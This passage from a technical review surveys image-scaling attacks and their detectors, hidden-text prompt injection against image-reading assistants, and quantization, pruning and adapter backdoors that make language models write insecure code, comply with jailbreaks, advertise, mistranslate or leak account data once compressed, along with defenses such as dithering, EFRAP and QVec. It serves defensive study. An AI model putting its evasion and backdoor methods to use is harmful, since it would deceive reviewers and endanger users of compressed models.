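One study tested the median and random filters and three detection methods described below. With four of the five defenses, attacking the scaling step and the classifier together was still more effective than attacking the classifier alone. With equal numbers of queries and a comparable limit on how much the image could change, one attack succeeded on 53% of ImageNet images when aimed directly at the classifier, 90% when it went through an unprotected scaling step, and 67% when the median filter protected that step.

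The median filter performs worse against adversarial examples than against attacks that turn one image into another, such as a sheep into a wolf. Turning a sheep into a wolf requires large changes to many pixel values, and shifting a window's median that far means rewriting much of the window. An adversarial example needs only slight shifts. Many pixels in a window of a natural photograph already have values close to the median, so an attacker can move it slightly by changing a few pixels.

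The random filter remained effective. Averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel in the window the same weight in the scaling step, as area scaling does directly. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer scaling algorithms that are robust by design to filters added in front of vulnerable ones. Accuracy alone would favor the median filter, which does less damage to clean images. Even with robust scaling, the classifier remains as vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples as before, because equal weighting only stops the scaling step from making them easier to hide.

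The 2020 claim therefore holds for the attack defined in that paper, in which the small image shows something unrelated to the large one. The researchers noted that they could not derive a general guarantee, because the number of changes an attacker needs depends on how different the source and target images are. The combined attack succeeds where that difference is small. The coarse hidden text of Zhao and colleagues is another exception, because it does not rely on a sparse set of pixels that a filter could repair.

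### Looking for signs of an attack

Prevention has the disadvantage that nobody learns about the attack. A company that collects training images from the public may want to know which contributor sent altered ones, and a company that uses a closed commercial system may be unable to change how the system resizes images. Detection can help in both cases, but the operator must then decide what to do with rejected images, which is why Quiring and colleagues did not consider detection sufficient in 2020.

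The oldest detection method is to shrink the image, enlarge the result to the original size and compare it with the original. An ordinary photograph becomes blurred but stays recognizable, while an attack image turns into the hidden target. Xiao and colleagues suggested this method in 2019, using color histograms for the comparison. A histogram records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are, so two quite different pictures can have similar histograms. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) defeated the histogram version with an adaptive attack.

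Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, combined three tests by majority vote:

- The round trip, with a comparison of the images themselves. One measure was the mean squared error between corresponding pixels, and another was the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure.
- A minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby. In an attack image this tends to bring out the planted pixels, so the filtered image differs strongly from the original.
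- A count of bright points in the image's frequency spectrum, a representation of the image as a sum of waves. Kim and colleagues found one bright point for nearly all ordinary photographs and several for nearly all attack images.

They set the thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack images. With thresholds set using examples of the attack, the combined system accepted 0.2% of attack images and rejected no clean ones. With thresholds set using only clean images, it accepted 0.2% or 0.3% of attack images (the paper gives both figures) and rejected 0.1% of clean ones. The individual tests took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary computer. Most of the attack images that got through failed to produce the target's label on commercial recognition services, so these errors may have done little harm.

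Three years later, in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) retested these methods under more varied conditions, and several did much worse. They used seven combinations of library and algorithm, with 585 successful attack images for each and 585 clean images. They used half of each set to adjust the tests so that about 1% of clean images would raise a false alarm, and the other half to measure the results.

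They also designed two groups of new tests. The first group uses the frequency spectrum. Planted pixels sit on a regular grid with a spacing of β, so across a row of *n* pixels the pattern repeats *n*/β times, which equals the width of the small image, *n*′. The spectrum of an attack image therefore has peaks at multiples of *n*′. A defender who knows the output size can look for peaks at those positions and ignore peaks elsewhere, which can also occur in ordinary photographs. One test measures how strong the spectrum is at the expected positions, and another measures how far each position is from the strongest nearby peak.

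The second group works on the pixels directly. It includes the round trip and a test that measures how much the selective median filter changes the image. The filter barely changes an ordinary photograph but removes the planted pixels from an attack image.

The table shows average accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing. In the first column, the attacker replaced the whole small image. In the second, the attacker changed only a patch covering less than 0.5% of the small image, as someone might do to hide a backdoor trigger in training data.

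| Test | Whole image | Small patch |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to expected peaks | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength at expected peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Median filter, compared by SSIM | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Round trip, compared by squared error | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Median filter, compared patch by patch | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Minimum filter, compared by SSIM | 85.2% | 49.8% |
| Round trip, compared by SSIM | 76.2% | 49.5% |
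| Count of bright points | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Counting bright points had been 98.9% accurate in tests by Kim and colleagues. Quiring, Müller and Rieck attribute its failure in the later test to natural peaks in ordinary photographs, such as those caused by the bars of a car's radiator grille. But the method raised no false alarms in that test, though such peaks would be expected to cause them. Its 50% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attack images therefore means that it missed every attack. The cause may lie in how the method counts peaks.

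Another disagreement has a simpler explanation. Kim and colleagues reported that peak signal-to-noise ratio could not separate clean images from attacks but that mean squared error could. This is impossible if both are computed correctly, since the ratio is just a logarithm of the error:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255) − 10 log₁₀(MSE)

Any threshold on one measure is equivalent to a threshold on the other. Quiring, Müller and Rieck found identical results for the two measures, and suspect an integer overflow in the earlier code.

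Small patches are harder to find because most of the image is unaltered, which hides the change in an overall comparison. Comparing the image section by section helps, as does checking its frequency spectrum, where even a small region of regularly spaced pixels leaves weak peaks. The best test was also less accurate on multicolored patches (78.8%) than on plain ones (89.8%). Adjusting the test on one kind of patch and using it on another made almost no difference, so a defender does not have to guess the attacker's pattern.

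Combining the best test from each group caught 86% of small-patch attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of clean images. At that rate, anyone screening a collection with a million clean photographs would have to deal with 20,000 false alarms, which could far outnumber the altered images.

### Hiding from the detectors

The frequency tests did best against ordinary attacks but were the easiest to evade. Quiring, Müller and Rieck showed that an attacker can weaken the expected peaks or add misleading ones. One such attack on whole images reduced the accuracy of the peak-distance test from 100% to 62%, while 99% of the altered images still produced the intended prediction. But the attack also reduced the brightness and contrast of the large images. Their average similarity to the originals fell to about 19 decibels, well below a strong match, although their content remained recognizable.

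The pixel-based tests should be harder to evade. Enlarging an image uses every pixel, usually more than once, so if the small image shows a wolf, the enlarged one will too. Comparing corresponding pixels will then show the difference. The median-filter test benefits from the strength of the filter, since an attacker who wants the planted pixels to survive filtering has to change the pixels around them. This argument is based on how the methods work and is supported by a check of the libraries' code and by earlier attacks on the filter. The 2023 study did not run new adaptive attacks on these tests. It also acknowledges that comparing images patch by patch may introduce a new weakness, which it did not test.

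Everything above concerns attacks that substitute new content. The combined attack of Gao and colleagues got past all three *Decamouflage* tests because the hidden change was too small. Scaling the attack images down and back up changed them no more than it changed clean photographs, and their spectra showed no extra bright points. Quiring, Müller and Rieck left this attack out of their study because it depends on a particular classifier.

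They recommend combining tests from both groups and using detection alongside prevention. An attacker then has to meet conflicting demands, since hiding the peaks in the frequency spectrum doesn't make the image look normal when it is scaled down and back up.

### Protecting assistants that read images

Defenses designed for classifiers only partly carry over to AI assistants, where the hidden content is often text. *Preprocessing*, meaning any filtering or resizing of inputs before the model receives them, takes little compute and requires no retraining. But the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes its protection as typically partial against adaptive attackers and limited against attacks that do not rely on fragile pixel-level noise. Zhao and colleagues' images do not rely on such noise, and the five generic transformations they tried gave little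 protection.

ScaleGuard, a detector that checks whether an image's content is consistent across several scales, was more successful. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of the matched clean images. After the attacker had one round to adapt, the success rate was 42.5% without the detector and 15.0% with it, so adapting made the attack weaker overall. A persistent attacker would have more than one round.

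Trail of Bits, which demonstrated the theft of calendar data described earlier, advises against relying on a less vulnerable scaling algorithm. It does not report testing area scaling, so its advice is not evidence that area scaling fails against its images. But developers who build on someone else's model often cannot choose the algorithm, and they can still follow the company's other recommendations.

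The first defense is to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If the service accepts only images that the model can take at full size, the model receives the same image that was reviewed, and an attacker has no difference between the two to exploit. Anthropic's option to return an error for oversized images has this effect. Users then have to shrink large photographs themselves, but they can look at the result before sending it.

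Where a service does transform images, Trail of Bits recommends always showing the user the image the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. This works against coarse hidden text as well as aliasing, because the preview is the transformed image itself. But someone has to look at the preview, and an agent that browses the web on its own may process many images that no person ever sees.

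The company considers limits on what an assistant can do to be the strongest defense. In particular, text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action, such as sending data to an outside address, unless the user explicitly confirms it. These limits also apply to instructions that arrive by other routes, such as a web page or an email.

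## How compressing a model's weights can change its behavior

Like resizing an image, quantizing a model turns many different originals into the same result. A reviewer can check an image by looking at it, but can't learn what a model does by looking at four billion weights and has to run it instead. The counterpart of a harmless-looking image is therefore a full-precision model that passes the reviewer's tests.

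### Rounding one block of weights

The simplest methods handle each block of weights separately. The table shows this process for a block of four weights and a list of nine allowed values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Real blocks hold more weights, and an 8-bit list can have up to 256 entries.

The scale is the largest weight, 0.80, and the steps are those from the first section: divide by the scale, round, and multiply back.

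| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Nearest allowed value | Weight the user runs | Originals with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | only 0.80, which sets the scale |
| −0.44 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.50 to −0.30 |
| 0.22 | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 0.06 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

The last column follows from rounding to the nearest value on the list. The boundaries lie halfway between neighboring values. For the third weight, they are 0.125 and 0.375, or 0.10 and 0.30 after multiplying by the scale. The model's author could set this weight to anything between 0.10 and 0.30, and the user's model would still use 0.20.

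The first weight cannot be changed in the same way, because it sets the scale. If it were 1.60, every interval would be twice as wide, and 0.22 would round to 0.40. One unusually large weight therefore makes the rounding coarser for its whole block.

The difference between the rounded weight and the original is the *residual*. In this block the residuals are 0, 0.04, −0.02 and −0.06. The quantized file does not contain them, so nobody can recover them from that file alone.

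In 2024, Egashira and colleagues studied three popular methods of this kind: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits per weight, and NF4 and FP4, which use 4. The methods differ in which values they allow. NF4's sixteen values are close together near zero, where most of a network's weights lie, so small weights have narrower intervals than large ones.

### How GGUF files choose their scales

Most GGUF files use a more elaborate family of methods, the *k-quants*. Their names look like Q4_K_M, where the number gives the bits per weight and the last letter shows how many layers get extra precision. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, wrote out the algorithm, which as far as they knew had existed only as source code. Instead of taking the scale from the largest weight, the software looks for one that makes the total rounding error small:

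1. It divides the weights into superblocks of 256, and each superblock into sub-blocks of 16 or 32.
2. It gives each sub-block a starting scale. The 2-, 4- and 5-bit types also have an offset, a number added to every weight in the sub-block.
3. It changes the scale slightly, rounds the weights, and calculates which scale and offset would best fit the rounded values. It repeats this several times.
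4. It rounds the scales and offsets themselves to save space.
5. It rounds the weights a final time, using the scales and offsets from step 4.

The fit in step 3 typically minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors,

Σ *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − (*Q*ᵢ · scale + offset))²,

where *x*ᵢ is an original weight, *Q*ᵢ is the whole number that represents it and *w*ᵢ is its importance. The formula for importance varies. In the 2-bit type it is the square of the weight, so errors in large weights count for more.

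All the weights in a sub-block influence its scale, so changing one can alter how the others round. A weight still has nearby values that round to the same result, but the exact interval can't be calculated from that weight alone, the way it was in the table above.

Users often apply the simple methods themselves while loading a model. K-quants take more computation to produce, so users usually download the files from a third-party uploader, who offers several sizes. By 2025 Hugging Face had more than 70,000 k-quant models, and users had downloaded such models over 100 million times.

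Other methods use calibration data. AWQ uses it to choose scales and then rounds each weight independently. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each rounding error, so each weight's rounded value depends on the weights rounded before it.

### Behavior that depends on the residuals

Suppose an attacker wants users to run a particular harmful quantized model. Many full-precision models round to it (its equivalence class, in the terms of the first section), and the attacker publishes one that behaves well. Each of the published model's billions of weights differs from its rounded value by a small residual, and together these residuals keep the harmful behavior from appearing until rounding removes them.

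The reviewer sees a model that has ordinary benchmark scores and passes safety tests. A malware scanner finds nothing, because the weight files contain only numbers. If a third party converts the model to GGUF and uploads it, the conversion runs normally and gives the uploader no reason to suspect anything. A user who trusts the uploader may know nothing about the original author. The user receives a capable model that, depending on the attack, may write insecure code, refuse ordinary requests or insert a brand name into its answers.

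The intervals that make this possible are narrow. In Qwen2.5-3B, Egashira and colleagues found that they were about 0.0007 wide on average for LLM.int8() and 0.007 for NF4. For k-quants, they had to estimate the intervals. When they checked their estimates on LLM.int8() and NF4, the estimates were three to four times narrower than the true intervals. The estimates also did not guarantee that every weight would round as planned. The attack still worked, so an attacker doesn't need the full interval or perfect control over how the weights round.

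### Insecure code, refusals and advertisements

The first demonstrations used image classifiers. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) tested a backdoor on three network designs and three standard image collections. The backdoor's trigger, a pattern in the image, had no effect on the 32-bit models. After conversion to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite or PyTorch Mobile, which prepare models for phones and small devices, the models gave images containing the trigger the label the attacker had chosen almost every time.

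Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the 32-bit models. Two of them also missed the backdoor in the converted models, where it was active, so little can be concluded from their results on the 32-bit models. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changing its software's settings would not solve the problem, because it comes from post-training quantization in general. Ma and colleagues cited image scaling as an earlier case of an attack on a standard processing step.

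In 2024, Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to language models and removed the trigger, so quantization alone activated the behavior. In the main experiment, models completed programs where one of four known Python vulnerabilities could easily arise, and an automatic code checker counted the completions that had none. The table gives the percentage of secure completions.

| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, LLM.int8() | Attacked, NF4 |
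|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 16.1 |
| Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 22.2 |

Three of the four attacked models wrote more secure code at full precision than the originals, so a team choosing a model for security might well prefer the attacked one. Ordinary programming tests would not reveal the attack either. StarCoder-3b solved 20.2% of one set of problems originally, 23.6% after the attack, and 19.8% when the attacked model was compressed to 8 bits. The 2.8% figure covers only situations chosen to invite those four vulnerabilities, so it does not mean that nearly all the model's code was insecure.

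All three StarCoder models did worst in 8-bit form, even though 8-bit rounding changes the weights less than 4-bit rounding does. Keeping more bits therefore does not by itself protect a model.

The same study attacked two general-purpose models so that quantization would make them refuse harmless requests in one experiment and mention a fast-food chain in another. At full precision, the attacked models showed each behavior on fewer than 1% of 1,500 test prompts. After quantization, they refused 23% to 39% of the prompts in the first experiment and named the chain in 36% to 75% of their answers in the second. Safety training did not prevent this in Phi-3-mini, which named the chain in 0.27% of its answers at full precision and in 47% to 72% after quantization.

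In the 2025 study, Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to GGUF. They prepared versions of Llama-3.1-8B that would misbehave when quantized with any of nine k-quant types, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which file a user will download. The table shows how often each unwanted behavior appeared.

| Behavior | Full precision | Lowest of nine types | Q4_K_M | Highest of nine types | Largest gap, in points |
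|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 55.6% | 63.9% | 88.7% | 88.7 |
| Advertising | 0.9% | 23.9% | 77.1% | 85.9% | 85.0 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 1.6% | 21.1% | 23.4% | 31.7% | 30.1 |

The study's headline results are its largest gaps, but a user would normally download only one type of compressed model. The choice of type matters a great deal for advertising but hardly at all for refusals, where even the largest effect leaves most requests answered.

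Another test measured *jailbreaking*, in which a model complies with harmful requests it should refuse. After the attack, four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion weights complied with 0% to 14.7% of such requests at full precision and 75.0% to 93.7% as Q4_K_M files. They also refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before, so ordinary users would have had little reason to complain.

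*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attack gets stronger when the training objective directly contrasts wanted and unwanted answers. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best refusal rate was 72.67%, compared with 25.33% for the 2024 method, and the best advertising rate was 75.73%, compared with 24.93%. The paper's headline rates, 86.00% for refusal and 92.40% for advertising, are higher than those for this model.

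The gain was smaller for jailbreaking, from 88.85% to 96.15%. That test counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply was useless to the person asking. But Song and colleagues also quantized the unaltered model, a comparison missing from the 2024 tables on code security. Its rates stayed below 5% on all three tests, so ordinary quantization loss cannot explain the results.

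### Mistranslations and unwanted actions

A model that refuses everything or keeps advertising hamburgers will attract attention. Later work studied errors that a user might not recognize.

Dardini and colleagues, whose work on equivalence classes appeared in the first section, attacked two translation models with about 1.2 billion weights each. The test consisted of 1,000 artificial military messages in English, which the models translated into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither attacked model confused friend and foe. After quantization, the models swapped the terms in these proportions of cases:

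| Model | LLM.int8() | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 55.96% | 82.27% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 83.32% | 85.02% |

A reader who knows only one of the languages cannot see such an error. But quantization also made the translations worse overall, lowering the models' scores on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, by 2 to 6 points. The messages came from templates with a limited vocabulary, which may have made the swaps easier to learn than they would be in real communications.

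The same study tested an attack meant to shift the political slant of summaries written by two small language models. Quantization moved the summaries to the right by 0.22 to 0.33, as scored by an automatic classifier on a scale from 0 to 1. These shifts were measured from each full-precision model, so they don't show that the original models were neutral.

An AI agent can do harm without anyone reading its output, because other software carries out its instructions. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) attacked six models that call external tools and have 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The attacks made an agent choose the wrong tool, insert an attacker's marker into an otherwise correct call, or recommend a particular travel company. They worked only when the model had been quantized and the text contained a trigger.

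The trigger never worked at full precision, but after quantization it worked in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. These figures come from whichever quantization method (LLM.int8(), NF4 or FP4) gave the strongest result for each model and task, so a typical user's risk would be somewhat lower. No method was consistently the strongest.

Liu and Yan first tried the 2024 attack unchanged. It activated reliably, but the quantized agents could no longer format tool calls properly, and they made about five calls on harmless requests that needed one. A user would soon discard such an agent, so an attacker also has to preserve its normal abilities after quantization.

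In a demonstration closer to real use, the researchers served one model from two addresses, using the same files on the same disk and changing only the quantization settings. The 16-bit service behaved normally, but the 4-bit service carried out the attack on every probe. In a simulated banking task, a quantized agent also copied private account details into an outgoing transaction, which the full-precision version never did.

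### A harmful adapter on a trusted model

In the attacks described so far, the attacker supplies the entire model, so a company could try to avoid them by using only models from developers it trusts. But many companies also add an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that specializes a model for one task without changing the original weights.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker needs to supply only a harmful adapter. The reviewer tests *W* + Δ*W*, where *W* is the trusted model's weights in one layer and Δ*W* is the adapter's contribution. The company deploying the model then quantizes *W* to save memory and runs *Q*(*W*) + Δ*W*, where *Q*(*W*) is the quantized weights. The two versions differ by the residual *Q*(*W*) − *W*, which the attacker can calculate in advance because the trusted model is public.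 The attacker can therefore design the adapter to produce wrong answers only when the residual is present.

Compressing an untampered model ordinarily produces residuals, and in this attack their appearance activates the harmful behavior. In the earlier attacks, the attacker created the residuals, which kept the model harmless until rounding removed them.

Li and colleagues altered three published adapters. The first screens content for safety, the second judges whether financial news is positive or negative, and the third selects which function a program should call. The attack changed the answer for one chosen category, for example by making the first adapter label a certain type of unsafe content as safe. The table gives the attack success rates, and its last column covers three of the five 4-bit methods at settings the researchers had left out when preparing the adapters.

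| Task | Full precision | Five 4-bit methods | Same methods, unaltered adapter | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 7.33% | 47.67–94.00% | 6.67–10.00% | 24.67–94.33% |
| Financial news | 1.33% | 94.33–100% | 0–4.33% | 39.00–99.67% |
| Function choice | 0% | 88.00–97.60% | 0% | 32.80–96.00% |

The unaltered adapter made the same mistake equally often, so the 7.33% rate at full precision is not a sign of tampering. The attack also worked with software the attackers had not used to prepare it. With Q4_K_M files, it succeeded in 44.00% of cases for financial news and 55.20% for function choice.

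The attack was much weaker with LLM.int8(), at 12% to 16%. A likely reason is that 8-bit rounding leaves smaller residuals, which this attacker cannot shape. The researchers had also prepared the adapters only for 4-bit methods, so a version designed for 8-bit methods might do better.

Some companies merge the adapter into the model before quantizing, which changes the residuals. Merging first reduced the attack's average success rate to between 43% and 63%, and the effect depended heavily on the quantization method. In the function task, success fell to 1.60% with AWQ but remained at 98.40% with simple rounding.

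### Guessing the quantizer

An attacker who publishes a model cannot choose how users will compress it, so the attacks in the studies above target several methods at once. This works well within a family of methods, such as LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, or the nine k-quant types, but the results are much less consistent across families.

Dardini and colleagues prepared models for 8-bit rounding alone and then compressed them with 4-bit methods. NLLB's rate of swapped terms fell from 83.99% at 8 bits to 46.33% with NF4 and 5.12% with FP4. M2M100's fell from 86.44% to about 6% with every 4-bit method. NF4 and FP4 use the same number of bits, so the gap between NLLB's two 4-bit results comes from where the boundaries between allowed values lie. NLLB's 8-bit rate was also far above the 55.96% in the main experiment, which suggests that results can vary considerably between versions of the same attack.

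GPTQ has been harder to attack, though not consistently. In the GGUF study, Egashira and colleagues used their method against GPTQ on a small Qwen model. Secure code fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but the advertising attack reached only 1.1%. In a small experiment, Liu and Yan got 0% with GPTQ and 87% with AWQ. They attribute the difference to GPTQ passing each rounding error on to later weights, which leaves no separate interval for each weight.

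This is a weak reason to rely on GPTQ. Neither study designed its attack for that method, and the adapter attack still succeeded against it in 47.67% to 100% of cases. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that uses outliers, unusually large weights that make rounding coarser for neighboring weights. The attack targets the more sophisticated methods that earlier attacks had failed to compromise. Li and colleagues describe it as covering GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF.

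### Discarded pixels and discarded residuals

Rounding changes almost every weight slightly, unlike nearest-neighbor scaling, which ignores most pixels. An attack on a model therefore relies on many tiny changes adding up, as in the toy model of the first section.

An attacker who plants pixels in an image has to keep them sparse enough that a person won't notice them. Changing a model's weights doesn't have this limit, because nobody inspects weights by eye, so the attacker can change all of them. The attacker only has to keep the weights within their intervals and make sure the model behaves well when someone runs it.

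An image attacker can make more room for changes by choosing a larger source image, which raises the scaling ratio. For a model, the room depends on the number of bits, which the user or uploader chooses, and on the scales, which depend on the author's weights. Egashira and colleagues found that the intervals were almost twice as wide in Phi-2 as in StarCoder-1b, because Phi-2 has more large weights. The largest drop in code security was also greater in Phi-2, at 80.1 points compared with 56.3 in StarCoder-1b. This is consistent with wider intervals giving an attacker more room, but the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in other ways.

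A defender can identify and repair the few pixels that control a scaled-down image, but almost every weight contributes to a quantized model's behavior, so a defender can't single out a few weights to repair.

*Pruning*, another way to compress a model, is closer to image scaling because it removes some weights. The software estimates each weight's importance and sets the least important weights, often half of the total, to zero. If a model's good behavior depends on those weights, pruning removes that behavior too.

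Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, demonstrated this on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using the three pruning methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The highest success rates were 95.7% for jailbreaking, 98.7% for refusing harmless requests and 99.5% for inserting chosen content. In image scaling, the sampling grid depends only on the sizes of the two images, but pruning selects weights by their values and often by calibration data as well. An attacker therefore has to predict which weights pruning will remove, and the study found that this is possible with high accuracy.

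### From the laboratory to public hubs

The largest models in these experiments have about 9 billion weights. Egashira and colleagues left out models of around 70 billion because they lacked the computing power, so their results don't show whether size makes the attack easier or harder. This gap matters less for people who run models on laptops, since they usually quantize small models.

Researchers made all the attacked models described here and tested most of them on standard or artificial prompts. Liu and Yan say they do not claim that any particular public model is poisoned. The success rates therefore apply once a user has chosen an attacked model and compressed it in a way the attacker anticipated. They don't measure how often that happens.

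A real attack could be hard to recognize because ordinary conversions also reduce quality. Patodiya found that some published files in Ollama's library barely work. A user who notices a bad translation or insecure code would probably blame the compression or the model's size. Telling an attack from an ordinary failure would require the original weights and a test that happens to trigger the behavior.

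## Changing how weights are rounded, the counterpart of robust resampling

Area scaling stops most image-scaling attacks by changing how images are resized, without requiring anyone to inspect them. Someone quantizing a model can similarly change how its weights are rounded. The attack relies on each weight rounding the way the attacker planned, so a defender can try to make enough weights round differently to stop the attack without badly degrading the model's performance.

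The defenses in this section need the full-precision weights and must run before or during quantization. They can protect a company that quantizes its own models, or an uploader who quantizes other people's, but not a user who downloads an already quantized GGUF file.

### Adding noise before rounding

The simplest method is to add a small random number to every weight and then quantize as usual. The first toy model shows why this can work. Its hundred weights of 0.26 all round up to 0.3, which raises the total from 26 to 30, past the threshold of 28.

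Suppose the defender first adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, half a rounding step. About 54 of the weights still round to 0.3, but 41 now round to 0.2 and the rest round to values a little further away. The total is about 26, give or take 0.6, so the model gives its original answer. Noise ten times weaker moves only about two weights into another interval and leaves the total near 29.8. With a standard deviation of 1, the total also averages 26, but a single attempt can easily be off by 10, so the answer is close to random.

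Audio engineers use the same technique, called *dithering*. Without noise, all hundred rounding errors are in the same direction. Enough noise makes each weight round up or down with probabilities that depend on its position between the two values, so the errors mostly cancel. The attacker also can't compute the result in advance, because the noise is generated only after the attacker publishes the model.

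Egashira and colleagues (2024) tried this on the attacked version of Phi-2, which wrote secure code at full precision and insecure code after 8-bit quantization. The last column shows how many standard programming problems the quantized model solved.

| Standard deviation of noise | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, 8-bit | Problems solved, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.0% | 18.5% | 43.6% |
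| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Noise of 0.001 removed almost all of the effect without visibly harming the model. The secure-code rate was even higher at 0.01, but at that level the model could hardly program, so the rate means little.

The right noise level depends on how wide the rounding intervals are. In Qwen2.5-3B, they average 0.0007 for LLM.int8() and 0.007 for NF4. If weights are spread evenly within intervals of these widths, noise of 0.001 moves about 73% of them into another interval with LLM.int8(), but only about 11% with NF4. Noise of 0.0001 moves about 11% and 1%, respectively.

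### Choosing the level without knowing the attack

The defender doesn't know whether the model contains a backdoor or what the backdoor would do. Ordinary benchmarks are enough to rule out noise of 0.01, because the model visibly breaks, but not to establish that 0.0001 is too weak. Phi-2 solved about as many problems at 0.0001 as at 0.001, and the two levels differed only on the security test.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, tried the same three levels on small image classifiers and found no setting that worked in every case. On one network at 8 bits, noise of 0.001 reduced one attack's success rate from 97.49% to 6.77%, but another attack still succeeded 65.32% of the time. At 4 bits, the second attack succeeded more than 96% of the time at every level.

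Egashira and colleagues call the Phi-2 result promising, but they want a thorough study of how adding noise affects a model beyond its benchmark scores before anyone builds the technique into quantization software.

### Reversing selected roundings

Random noise changes many roundings that have nothing to do with the attack. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the ones that do. A weight normally lies between two allowed values, and ordinary quantization rounds it to the nearer one. The researchers instead rounded some of the weights in backdoored image classifiers to the farther one. Doing this to the 10% of weights with the largest rounding errors cut attack success to nearly zero, while doing it to those with the smallest errors helped less.

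Large errors are changed first because they contribute most to the shift that activates the backdoor. They also belong to weights almost halfway between two values, so rounding these weights the other way causes only slightly more error. With steps of 0.1, rounding 0.26 to 0.2 instead of 0.3 raises the error from 0.04 to 0.06, whereas rounding 0.29 to 0.2 raises it from 0.01 to 0.09.

At 4 bits, this crude version also hurt accuracy, probably because some of the reversed weights mattered for ordinary images. The finished defense, EFRAP, therefore learns a rounding direction for every weight. It works through the network layer by layer and minimizes the sum of three terms:

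- A penalty for keeping the usual direction, which is larger for weights with larger rounding errors.
- The squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after quantization, (*Wx* − *Q*(*W*)*x*)², where *x* is the layer's input for a calibration image.
- A penalty for indecision, which pushes each choice toward a clear "up" or "down".

In the toy model, the second term is smallest when 60 weights round up and 40 round down, because the total is then exactly 26. The term also matters in practice. In one 4-bit test, EFRAP without the second and third terms reduced accuracy from 81.31% to 51.47%, while full EFRAP raised it to 85.16%.

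EFRAP needs unlabeled images amounting to about 1% of the training set, but no examples of the attack. It took about seven minutes to quantize a small network. Li and colleagues tested it against three attacks on two image collections, at 8 and 4 bits. Attack success fell from at least 96% to between 0.5% and 4.25%, and accuracy rose in all twelve cases. They suggest accuracy rose because the backdoor had been using up some of the compressed network's limited capacity.

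When Yang and colleagues at another laboratory ran EFRAP on other networks, it often worked just as well, but it left attack success at 47.48% in one 8-bit case and 38.62% in one 4-bit case.

The supplement to *Nearest Is Not Dearest* (2024) describes three adaptive attackers. The first trained a backdoor to survive both ordinary rounding and rounding every weight in the opposite direction. At 8 bits, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time with ordinary rounding and 98.57% with every weight reversed, but only 1.74% against EFRAP, which typically reverses between 1% and 40% of the weights in a layer. The second attacker reversed weights at random during training. The third ran EFRAP during training, which should make it the hardest to stop, but a full version would have taken nearly 190 days on one graphics processor. The researchers instead ran a faster approximation, which failed, so EFRAP's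 resistance to a well-funded attacker remains uncertain.

### Moving weights away from their rounded values

In 2026, researchers proposed several defenses for language models. QVec, the method of Yang and colleagues, first quantizes the model to obtain the residuals, δ = *Q*(*W*) − *W*. It then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction,

*W*′ = *W* − αδ,

and quantizes *W*′ instead of *W*. The number α sets the size of the move.

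A weight starts at a distance |δ| from its rounded value and ends at (1 + α)|δ|. With evenly spaced values, its rounding changes only if the new distance is more than half a step. At α = 0.3, this happens to weights whose |δ| is above about 38% of a step. If the values of |δ| are spread evenly, the share of affected weights is α/(1 + α), or 23% in this case. QVec therefore reverses the roundings with the largest errors, much like the early experiments that led to EFRAP, but it has no term that preserves the layer's outputs.

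This can overcorrect. In the toy model, every residual is 40% of a step, so QVec at α = 0.3 rounds all hundred weights down to 0.2. The total falls to 20 and the model answers "no" again, but the total is now further from its original value than it was after ordinary rounding. Something similar may have happened in a test on StarCoder-1b, where the attacked model wrote secure code 49% of the time at full precision, 2.7% after 8-bit quantization and 77% after QVec.

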